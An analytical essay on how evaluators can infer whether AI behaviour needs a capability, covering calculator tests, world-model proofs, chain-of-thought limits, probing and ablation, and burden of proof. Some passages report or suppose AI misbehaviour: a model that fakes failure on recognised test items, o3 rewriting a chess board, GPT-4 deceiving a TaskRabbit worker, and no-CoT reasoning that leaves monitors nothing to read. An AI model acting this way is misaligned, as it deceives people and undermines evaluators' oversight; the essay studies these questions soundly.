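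These experiments interfere with the calculator and leave the model's arithmetic alone, so they can show that a model has arithmetic and sometimes uses it. To show that a behaviour needs arithmetic, an experimenter would have to remove the arithmetic and leave the calculator working. Whether the assistant needs arithmetic also depends on what the shop wants it to do when the calculator is down. It will need arithmetic if it is supposed to give a refund figure anyway, but not if it is supposed to apologise and pass the customer to a colleague.

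### How much does "never" cover?

The shop's evaluator was thinking of refunds when he said "never". Customers also ask whether two packs of six at £9 each are cheaper than a pack of twelve at £17, or how much more they have to spend to get free delivery. The assistant may answer these questions without calling the calculator, and a search of the logs for calculator calls will miss those conversations. The evaluator also has to decide whether "never" includes the hours when the calculator is down or returns pence instead of pounds. If he leaves those hours out, he should say that his claim is about the model and a working calculator together.

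Even if the model doesn't need arithmetic now, that may change. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a version that skips the calculator for easy sums, and the old logs would then be evidence about a different model. Or the shop may put the assistant on a telephone line that has no tools. The evaluator could defend a narrower claim, such as that, until the next update, this model answers refund questions on the website without relying on its own arithmetic, as long as the calculator responds correctly.

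Even this narrower claim covers every situation in its range. A single refund for which the assistant relied on its own arithmetic would refute the claim, but the evaluator would have to establish that the assistant did so. The right figure might have appeared earlier in the conversation, and the objection to inferring a capability from a task that needs it also applies here. No finite sample of conversations can verify the claim unless it includes every case in the range.

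Two imaginary models show how badly a finite sample can mislead. Suppose each is given 500 sums to do without a calculator. The first contains only a table of the right answers to those sums, so it gets full marks but can't do any others. The second recognises the 500 sums and sends them to a component that returns wrong answers, but does all other arithmetic well, so it scores zero despite having the capability. A sample could mislead the evaluator about need in the same way, because a model could copy the calculator's answers in every conversation he samples and rely on its own arithmetic in all the others.

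Nobody thinks that the shop has bought either of these, but its scores would be the same if it had. We rule them out because of assumptions about how people build and train models, and an evaluator who generalises from a test should state the assumptions he makes. Some are easy to support. For instance, if he writes new questions after the model has finished training, he doesn't have to worry that it memorised them. The assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it is harder to support, and two people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same score. More tests of the same kind may not settle the disagreement, because they too are a finite sample. Anyone who predicts from experience has this problem in some form, and it is no reason to stop testing.

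### What "there is no good evidence" defeats

Somebody at the shop objects that there is no good evidence that the assistant never needs arithmetic, since it could be producing the same refunds in several ways. If the evaluator meant the trivial reading, he needs no such evidence, because the lookup table proves his claim. But the claim gives him no reason to skip the arithmetic tests, because it would still be true if the assistant did every sum itself.

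If he meant the substantive reading, the objection defeats his argument. His logs fit all three assistants in the table, and the existence of a calculator shows at most that this assistant could get by without arithmetic, so he isn't justified in claiming that it actually does so. He may still be right, because the objection is only to his evidence and gives no reason to think that the assistant relies on arithmetic. The same logs also don't justify a colleague's insistence that the assistant must be doing arithmetic because the refunds are correct.

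The objector can also go too far, by claiming that no evidence could ever support the substantive reading because some other system could always have produced the same outputs. This repeats the trivial reading, which doesn't count against the evaluator any more than it supported him. The shop's assistant is one particular model with a limited memory, and a researcher with access to its parameters can look inside it, change something and check whether it still gets the refunds right.

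## How to test whether a behaviour needs a capability

For only a few tasks, researchers have proved that no system can do the task without a certain capability. In those cases, a researcher can tell that a model needs the capability without looking inside it, as long as the model meets the proof's assumptions.

### A proof about general agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can act intelligently without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have such an internal model.

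Richens and colleagues consider an idealised agent that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal may be a single condition, such as reaching the kitchen, a sequence of conditions, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. They define a "world model" as a set of estimates of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

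Suppose the agent is a robot in front of a door that sticks. A push opens the door 70% of the time, and after each push the robot can shut the door and try again. The robot always gets at least 90% of the best available chance (δ = 0.1). A tester who doesn't know the 70% can find it out from the robot's choices:

1. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can raise its left arm and then have at most six of its next ten pushes succeed, or it can raise its right arm and then have more than six succeed.
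2. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so all it can do is pick the likelier alternative. The chance of more than six successes is about 65%. Raising the left arm would leave the robot with 35%, which is too far below the best, so it has to raise its right arm.
3. She repeats the goal with other numbers in place of six. At seven the odds reverse, because the chance of more than seven successes is only 38%, and the robot has to raise its left arm.
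4. She divides the number at which the robot changed arms by the number of pushes. Seven out of ten gives her 0.7.

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the error is at most 0.22 if the robot is this good at goals up to depth 11, and at most 0.07 if it is this good up to depth 101. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore carry more accurate information about its environment.

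Any system that makes the same choices gives the tester the same estimates, so the usual objection to arguments from need, that some other system could behave the same way without the capability, doesn't work here. Even a lookup table that stores the correct arm for every goal would give those estimates, which shows how little it takes to "contain" a world model in this sense. The table contains the 0.7 only in the way that a set of yes-or-no answers contained the product 408, which the tester had to assemble for herself. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

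An agent that aims only at the next state needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chose perfectly. An agent that plans further ahead may still be ignorant of rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the bound at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. So an evaluator who wants to find out whether an agent knows about rare accidents can't infer this from its general competence.

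No real agent comes close to its best chance of success at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet the theorem's assumption. They trained them in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

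Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. (At one half, the robot could toss a coin to choose an arm, and the tester would learn nothing.) Cifuentes also extended it to environments that the agent sees only in part, and found that even an agent to which every state looks the same must contain a world model. This is because, for the goals in this proof, an agent can do as well as possible by using its knowledge only for the first move, choosing the right arm, and then wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, and that an agent may not need such knowledge if its goals concern what it observes rather than the true state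 of the world.

The claim that "any sufficiently general agent needs a world model" is true if having a world model means carrying the information. It doesn't follow that the agent could state the probabilities or that it thinks ahead. The theorem covers only world models, so an evaluator can't cite it to argue that processing a refund needs arithmetic.

### What a model can't do without writing its steps

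Some proofs bear on whether a model needs to write intermediate steps to do something complicated. Developers already depend on this need when they monitor models by reading the chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer. If a model could do something harmful and complicated without writing any steps, the monitor would have nothing to read.

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer can work on all parts of the input at once but has to wait for the layer below. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in a row when each depends on the one before. Writing out a step gets round the limit because the step becomes part of the input for another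 pass through the whole stack.

Someone shuffles five cups many times and then asks where each cup has ended up. A person would follow the shuffles one by one, but a transformer that must answer immediately has to combine them all within its fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses this problem, stated as combining rearrangements of five objects, as an example of what written steps make possible. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another example, deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

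The argument behind these examples depends on an unproved assumption. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys work that compares transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. Without written steps, transformers of the usual kind fall within a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but they are enough for problems like the cups if their number grows in proportion to the length.

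If the conjecture is right, a transformer of fixed depth needs written steps to handle arbitrarily long lists of shuffles, however well it is trained. That is a much stronger conclusion than any number of failed tests could support. But it doesn't establish how long a list must be before a particular model needs those steps. A model may track 20 shuffles without writing anything and fail at 200, and the harmful acts an evaluator is worried about may be short enough for the model to carry out without written steps.

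The proofs also assume that the input goes through each layer once, but a looped transformer runs it through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites work showing that such a model can match the deterministic computations of a chain of thought in the same number of rounds, without having to write any of them out as text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* therefore suggests measuring the longest chain of dependent calculations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. An evaluator who says that a model "needs" to write its reasoning should know that number, or at least whether the model loops.

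Evaluators can partly measure how much a model can do when it must answer at once, and the newest measurements show large gains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks with no chain of thought. On one set of causal reasoning problems, Astra got 100% right, compared with 44% for the earlier GPT-5.5. On competition mathematics, Astra got 77% and GPT-5.5 got 39%. Astra still did poorly on some puzzles, with 31% on sudoku and 15% on a number puzzle called KenKen.

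The post also estimates Astra's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would take. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. The calculation for Astra gave two and a half hours with no upper bound, because Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the sets and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, between two and 96 hours long, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from eight minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and would say only that the horizon, if Astra has one, is probably above eight minutes. The commenter is right, because an upper limit that comes from imaginary failures isn't evidence that the model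 lacks anything. But even eight minutes would exceed the researchers' own forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that their median prediction had been that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

A smaller and less formal test gives a better idea of what Astra does. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes 24 questions that require several facts in a row. To answer one of them, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%.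 The author invented many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The author suspects that a looped design helps Astra. A limit on serial computation would be expected to make scores fall as the chain grows, but the limit now allows longer chains than it did before.

OpenAI agrees in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, and cites British government tests that suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the time horizon. OpenAI considers this a problem for monitoring. An evaluator who assumed in 2025 that a model would have to write out any worrying plan may have been right about the models of the time, but she would have to check again now.

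### Looking for a board inside a model

When no theorem covers the capability, a researcher can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. The classic experiment, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used a small Othello model like the ones used to rule out a table of memorised games. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The researchers gave the model only lists of moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. The question was whether the model needed to keep track of the board, as a person would, or had another way to continue the lists.

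The researchers trained 64 small networks, known as probes, to read the board from the model's activations. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), each probe had to classify one square as black, white or empty. The probes worked, so the activations carried information about the board. This is only limited evidence that the model had worked out the position, because the list of moves determines the board, and a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a bare record of the moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* also warns that probes can rely on accidental correlations.

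So the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different board, say with one disc's colour reversed, and looked at which moves the model then predicted as legal. In at least some situations, the moves fitted the altered board rather than the real game. This is much better evidence than the probe's success, because it shows that the information affects what the model does.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that the model uses a simpler code, recording each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A probe can read this code by taking only a weighted sum of the activations, so it is less likely that the probe is working out the board itself. The researchers could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations.

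Even so, the model may rely on many local rules instead of the general procedure for flipping discs that a person learns. Each rule would cover a few squares in a few circumstances ("if somebody has just played here and the next two discs are these colours, flip the first"). The same 2023 study found hints that several separate circuits might predict legal moves near the end of a game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) adds that Othello models tend to generalise according to which moves are legal next. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a model that generalises this way keeps the information it needs for its task but may lose other information about the board. An evaluator could therefore be right that the model uses a representation of the board but wrong to conclude that it knows the rules well enough to deal with any position.

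Another limitation of the intervention is that it shows the model used the board, not that it needed it. The model followed a false board, but the intervention didn't show what it would do with no board at all. The experiments with a faulty calculator had the same limitation, since models copied the calculator's wrong answers to sums they could have done without it.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

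Planetary orbits provide a good test of need. Johannes Kepler described them accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, so accurate prediction of orbits doesn't need Newtonian mechanics. But we can't learn from history whether a particular model predicts orbits as Kepler did, as Newton did or in some third way.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests this with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and checks how it extrapolates. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should readily learn to predict the force on a planet, since the force follows from the masses and positions. The researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits, which it did well, and then adapted it to predict forces. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law. It seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but not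 for forces.

The model's excellent predictions of how planets move did not require it to discover gravity, though somebody who knew only those predictions could easily have used the argument from need to conclude that they did. Its failure on forces doesn't prove that it hasn't learned gravity, because the probe tests for one particular theory, and a little adaptation might not bring out everything the model has learned. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that models which do better on these probes do better when trained for new tasks that depend on the same underlying theory, so the probe seems to measure something of practical use.

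The orbit result is compatible with Richens and colleagues' proof that general agents must have world models, because the orbit model has one task and pursues no goals, so it isn't a general agent. The two papers also mean different things by "world model". For Richens and colleagues, it is a model that predicts what happens next, which the orbit model does very well. The orbit study was looking for the law behind the predictions. *MetaOthello* (2026) identifies a third sense, used in research on models' internals, where a world model is a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, such as the position on a board. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is still surprisingly ambiguous. An evaluator who reads that a model "needs a world model" should ask whether this means a representation of the current state, an ability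 to predict what happens next, or a grasp of the law behind the predictions.

### Taking the capability away

The most direct test of need is to remove the capability. For the shop's assistant, the test would go like this:

1. Measure how well the assistant does sums without the calculator, and how often it gives the right refund with it.
2. Delete or alter the parts of the model that seem to do the sums.
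3. Test the sums again without the calculator. If the assistant can still do them, the removal has failed, and its refunds will show nothing about need.
4. Test things that shouldn't depend on arithmetic, such as reading a price back to a customer. If these get worse, the deletion has damaged more than its target.
5. Give the assistant the refund questions again, with the calculator working.

If the assistant can no longer do sums but still gets the refunds right, it didn't need arithmetic for those refunds. This is the substantive sense of the evaluator's claim, at least for the cases he tried, and the result is his first direct evidence on it. If the refunds fail while everything else still works, the assistant needed either arithmetic or something that was lost with it.

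The easiest mistake is to skip the third step. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, while a language model was recalling facts. When they removed one layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to help it cope with damage. The damaged model still produced the fact, so a researcher who looked only at its answer might have concluded that the deleted layer played no part in recalling it.

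A behaviour doesn't need a particular layer if another layer can take over, but it may still need the capability, which may have survived in the second layer. For example, if an assistant still handles refunds correctly after a researcher deletes a layer because another layer now does the arithmetic, it may need arithmetic as much as before. To find out, the researcher has to remove every part of the model that can do arithmetic, and she can only confirm this by testing the model's arithmetic.

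McGrath and colleagues also found that some late layers reduce the probability of the model's leading answer. Deleting one of these layers might make a behaviour stronger. A researcher who expects a deletion either to break a behaviour or to leave it unchanged could easily misread that result.

Skipping the fourth step leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the part that adds prices also distinguishes digits. Without it, the assistant can't copy £46.92 from the calculator, and the refunds fail. It would be wrong to conclude that refunds need addition, because they failed when the assistant lost the ability to distinguish digits. A useful control is to delete other parts of about the same size. If the refunds fail whichever part the evaluator removes, she has learned that the model is fragile, but little about whether refunds need arithmetic.

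Instead of removing a capability from a trained model, researchers can keep it from developing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, as measured by proxy tasks, and the researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

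This is good evidence that a model of that size doesn't need to know about biological weapons to be useful for other things. Unlike a lookup table, the filtered model exists and people can run it, so the knowledge is dispensable in a practical sense. But the unfiltered model is a different model, and it might still draw on that knowledge when it answers a question about vaccines. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to remove the knowledge after training, with all the difficulties of deletion.

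The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering removed the knowledge but not the ability to read and apply a document. An evaluator who claims that a filtered model can't help with a biological weapon therefore has to specify whether the model can search the web.

The table sets out what an evaluator may conclude from each kind of evidence.

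| Evidence | What it supports | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that general agents contain world models (Richens and colleagues) | Any agent this capable carries accurate information about its environment | The agent does well across the required goals, in an environment of the right kind | Whether the agent uses the information or could state it |
| Proof of what one pass can't compute (Kolaitis and Sengupta) | A transformer of fixed depth needs written steps for some problems once they are long enough | An unproved conjecture holds, and the model doesn't loop | How long is long enough for a particular model |
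| A probe reads the capability's contents from the activations | The information is present | The probe isn't working out the answer itself | Whether the model uses the information |
| Editing the activations changes the behaviour | The model uses the information in the cases tested | The edit changes nothing else that matters | Whether the model could manage without it |
| A model fails to carry a theory over to a new task (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) | Its success on the old task probably didn't depend on that theory | The new task is a fair test of the theory | Whether more adaptation would bring the theory out |
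| A model trained without the knowledge still does the task (*Deep Ignorance*) | The knowledge is dispensable for that task in practice | Separate tests confirm that the knowledge is missing | Whether a model that has the knowledge relies on it |
| The behaviour survives deletion | This model doesn't need the capability in the cases tested | The capability has really gone, and no other part has taken over | Cases outside the test, and whether the intact model uses the capability |
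| The behaviour stops after deletion | This model needs the capability or something deleted with it | Unrelated abilities survive, and deleting other parts has no such effect | Which of the deleted functions mattered |

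## Who should carry the burden of proof

Evaluators usually have to decide what to test before anybody has looked inside the model or deleted anything from it. The web-page evaluator dropped the buffer-overflow test because nobody had shown her that the assistant could write exploits. A colleague could put the burden of proof on her instead, and say that she should keep the test until somebody showed that it couldn't.

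### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

People use the phrase for at least three things:

- A **starting probability** is how likely a claim is before the evidence under discussion comes in.
- A **decision rule** fixes what people do while they are still uncertain. It depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.
- A **duty to produce evidence** falls on a particular person or organisation. It settles who has to do the work, and what everybody else will assume if they don't do it.

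A criminal trial involves all three, and they can favor different sides. A juror may think the defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit, because she considers it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The prosecution has to bring the evidence whatever she thought at the start.

Arguments about AI often move from one meaning of "burden of proof" to another without giving a reason. Suppose the evaluator says that an assistant for building web pages is unlikely to write exploits, so anyone who thinks it can should prove it, and until then the company may release it. She has moved from a probability to a duty for somebody else, and then to a decision. She may be right about the probability, but the company may be the only party able to run the test, and even a 5% chance of an exploit may be too high to justify release. Her colleague makes the same mistake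 in reverse if he argues that an exploit would be a disaster, so the assistant can probably write one.

### Clever animals and eager observers

Animal psychologists have argued about the sceptical default for more than a century. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of their field, had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to do it again, though an admirer might have thought it understood latches. In 1894 Morgan published the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which forbids researchers to attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

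Ape language research in the 1960s and 1970s shows what can happen without that sort of caution. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Lessons from a Chimp* as a warning to AI researchers. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language, and she became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced that language was no longer unique to humans.

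The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. He recorded many hours of video of Nim with the trainers, counted the signs, and saw that the trainers were cueing Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" ran to 16 signs and only repeated a request for an orange. Nim could have produced it by signing more or less at random until the orange arrived. The other researchers had never ruled out that explanation for their own animals. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

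Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, find similar faults in research on "scheming". A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. One study counted a model as having hacked a chess game if it rewrote the board, but also if it made an unexpected move, because it might have been trying to confuse its opponent. A model that plays badly would fit that definition too. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

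Another study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a program that distinguishes indoor photographs from outdoor ones would know whether its own computer was indoors. They also recommend control conditions with a harmless story. For example, if a model wavers between two desserts when its instructions conflict, researchers should be less alarmed when it wavers over a command to shut itself down.

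Most of this criticism applies to claims about what models tend to do, and to tests in which a person has to interpret the output. Nobody has to interpret a buffer overflow exploit, because it either works or it doesn't. But a tester can still cue a model. In a well-known case, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

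### Does the sceptic need evidence too?

Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, distinguishes two ways of following the canon. Many comparative psychologists assume that a lower process is at work until the evidence rules it out. Buckner prefers to remain agnostic until an experiment separates the two explanations. The two approaches differ on the three shop assistants whose logs were identical while the calculator worked. A strict follower of the canon would assume that the shop had the assistant that can't do sums, while an agnostic would withhold judgment and break the calculator to find out which one it had.

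The strict version needs a reason to think that lower processes are more likely, and the usual reason is simplicity. But Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also credits the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick with distinguishing two kinds of simplicity, one that favors the fewest mental processes and one that favors the fewest evolutionary changes. Chimpanzees are so closely related to us that an explanation in which they share our understanding of causes may involve fewer evolutionary changes, even though it gives them an extra mental process.

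It also isn't obvious that a language model that has memorised the answers to addition problems is simpler than one that adds. In Levesque's example, a pamphlet of instructions for adding is far shorter than a book that lists every sum.

*Doing away with Morgan's canon* (Fitzpatrick, 2008) proposes replacing the canon with a rule that requires evidence for preferring a lower explanation as well as a higher one. Buckner quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober to similar effect: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". The canon can still be useful. If researchers already know that an animal can learn by association, they have good reason to rule out association as the explanation for its behaviour before they credit it with a higher ability. Evaluators likewise have good reason to rule out memorisation before they conclude that a model can add.

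Sceptics can also set the standard too high. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals against an exaggerated picture of what people do. His example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others perceive or think. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli won't credit chimpanzees with it unless they reason abstractly about mental states in many kinds of situation, but he concedes that people seldom do so in everyday life. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same complaint about AI research, where critics examine the machine's score closely and the human score hardly at all. An evaluator should find out how many long sums the shop's staff get wrong before saying that the shop's assistant "can't really do arithmetic" because it gets some wrong.

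*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* (anthropectomy means denying animals human-like traits) treats the canon as a biased principle but doesn't call for everyone to give it up, arguing that a field benefits when researchers with opposite biases compete. That may well be true of a science with decades to settle a question, but it isn't much help to an evaluation team with a release date next month.

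### "Extraordinary evidence" for language models

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, thinks that scepticism is more justified for language models than for animals. Psychologists could see what an animal did but not the mechanism behind it. With a language model, he argues, we know the mechanism because people built it. The model continues a text according to statistical relations between words, much as a pigeon learns to peck a lit button that brings it food. He concludes that it would take extraordinary evidence to show that the model contains any cognitive processes.

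Roitblat asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it answered that they weigh the same. He then found thousands of web pages with the question about a pound of each, but only one with his version, and that page appeared after ChatGPT's training. He thinks the answer came from the familiar wording and not from what the question meant.

He is probably right about the feathers, and he at least gives a reason for his low starting probability. But the reason is weaker than it looks, because people know much less about what the training produced than about how they trained the model. The small Othello model, for example, was trained only to continue lists of moves, but it came to use a representation of the board.

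According to *Deflating Deflationism*, an argument like Roitblat's would have to show that the low-level explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the low-level explanation is better. People can add even though nerve cells explain what they do. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next word may still be able to add, because predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. But some explanations do compete. If a model reports conscious experiences, its training on millions of such reports may completely explain why.

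Even where a low-level explanation competes with one that cites a capability, the low-level one may be worse. "It is only multiplying matrices" fits any output a model could give, so nobody can use it to predict what the model will get right. If we instead say that the model can add, we can predict its answers to sums that nobody has tried yet.

*Deflating Deflationism* puts the burden on people who want to rule out mental explanations, and recommends crediting models with undemanding states such as beliefs until there is a reason not to. That seems a fair starting point for interpreting a conversation. But the shop's evaluator needs to know whether one particular model can add five prices without a calculator, and he should test that instead of relying on a default assumption.

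Some sceptics go further than Roitblat and hold that behaviour is no evidence at all of a cognitive ability unless there is also a theoretical reason to expect it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, proves that this has an absurd consequence. Take a sceptic who thinks that understanding language depends on "grounding", a connection between words and things in the world. Rushing ascribes four beliefs to her:

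1. Passing a language test doesn't, by itself, make it more likely that a system understands language.
2. If the system has grounding, passing does make it more likely.
3. If the system lacks grounding, failing makes it less likely.
4. Among systems that pass, grounding makes understanding more likely.

Anyone who holds all four must also believe that a system which *fails* the test is more likely to have grounding than one which passes. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the sceptic assigns these probabilities that a system understands language:

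| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has grounding | 90% | 70% |
| Lacks grounding | 30% | 10% |

The first belief implies that the overall probability of understanding is the same for systems that pass and systems that fail. Suppose it is 40%. Among systems that pass, the probability is 90% with grounding and 30% without, so the average is 40% only if one system in six has grounding. Among systems that fail, the figures are 70% and 10%, so half must have grounding. The sceptic should therefore think that a system that fails, such as a rubbish bin, is more likely to have grounding than one that passes, such as a student who answers her questions.

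Rushing also considers a milder rule, under which behaviour counts for very little. It leads to the same result unless a pass was nearly certain beforehand. Rushing finds that exception absurd too, because writing poems and solving maths problems would then have to be commonplace. Both are now commonplace among chatbots, so this part of the argument is less convincing than it was.

The proof doesn't affect a sceptic who is certain that language models have no grounding, since she gives the top row of the table no weight. But her case depends entirely on that certainty, and she needs evidence for it. The proof also applies only to probabilities. A journal editor could refuse to print claims of understanding without a theory, even if she thought a good test score made them more likely. She would be imposing a duty to produce evidence, and Rushing's proof doesn't count against that.

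### Opposite defaults from the same evidence

Rushing was defending people who test models for dangerous abilities. Sceptics accuse these evaluators of seeing abilities that aren't there. Some safety researchers might accept the charge and say they would rather see too much than too little, since a missed danger could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject this reply. They argue that researchers who let the stakes influence how they assess evidence are prone to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field.

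They are right about assessing evidence, but the stakes can still affect how people act on it. Buckner describes a low-ranking animal that runs away at the slightest sign of anger in a dominant one. Running does it little harm and failing to notice real anger could be fatal, so the animal is right to run even when the dominant one is probably not angry.

An evaluator can do the same calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a skill, after all the evidence is in. Let *F* be the cost of acting as if it has the skill when it doesn't, and *M* the cost of acting as if it lacks the skill when it has it. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should act as if the model has the skill whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever

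*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that the web-page assistant can write working exploits for buffer overflows, and that a model with this skill can also find the overflows. The costs here are invented:

| Decision | *F*: wrongly assuming the skill | *M*: wrongly assuming it is missing | Assume the skill above | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher considers publishing that the model has the skill | 9 | 1 | 90% | Don't publish |
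| The company considers adding safeguards against exploits | 1 | 99 | 1% | Add them |
| A customer considers relying on the model to find overflows in its own code | 4 | 1 | 80% | Hire a person |

The researcher and the company agree about the evidence but adopt opposite defaults. The company's expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it adds the safeguards and 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 if it leaves them out. The researcher's expected loss is 7.2 from publishing and 0.2 from waiting.

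The customer's case shows that assuming too much ability isn't always the safe choice. If the customer relies on a skill that the model doesn't have, the overflows stay in the customer's code and nobody looks for them. A company that counts on one model to catch another's mistakes is in the same position.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much harm each choice would do. If the safeguards blocked so much legitimate security work that their harm was 40 instead of 1, the company's threshold for using them would rise from 1% to 29%, and it should leave them out. A preference for caution can't settle the decision without estimates of the harm from using the safeguards and the harm from omitting them.

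### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

Akash (2023) argues in *Reframing the burden of proof*, also published as *Shifting the burden of proof*, that developers should have to show that their models are safe. He objects to assuming that a model is safe unless outside evaluators find evidence of danger, and gives three reasons. First, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, the worst outcome, is far worse than a delay of some years or decades. Second, evaluators may be unable to detect many dangerous abilities, especially if a model hides them. Third, developers have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors.

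The essay compares AI with medicine in the United States, where a company has to test a drug and get government approval before selling it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) extends the comparison to other high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer or manufacturer also has the burden of proof.

Developers' greater resources are a better reason to give them the burden of proof than the size of the worst outcome. The worst outcome justifies a cautious decision rule, but a regulator could be just as cautious and pay auditors to do the testing. The argument from resources also applies to the web-page evaluator, who works for the company and can have the assistant tested for exploits before any customer sees it.

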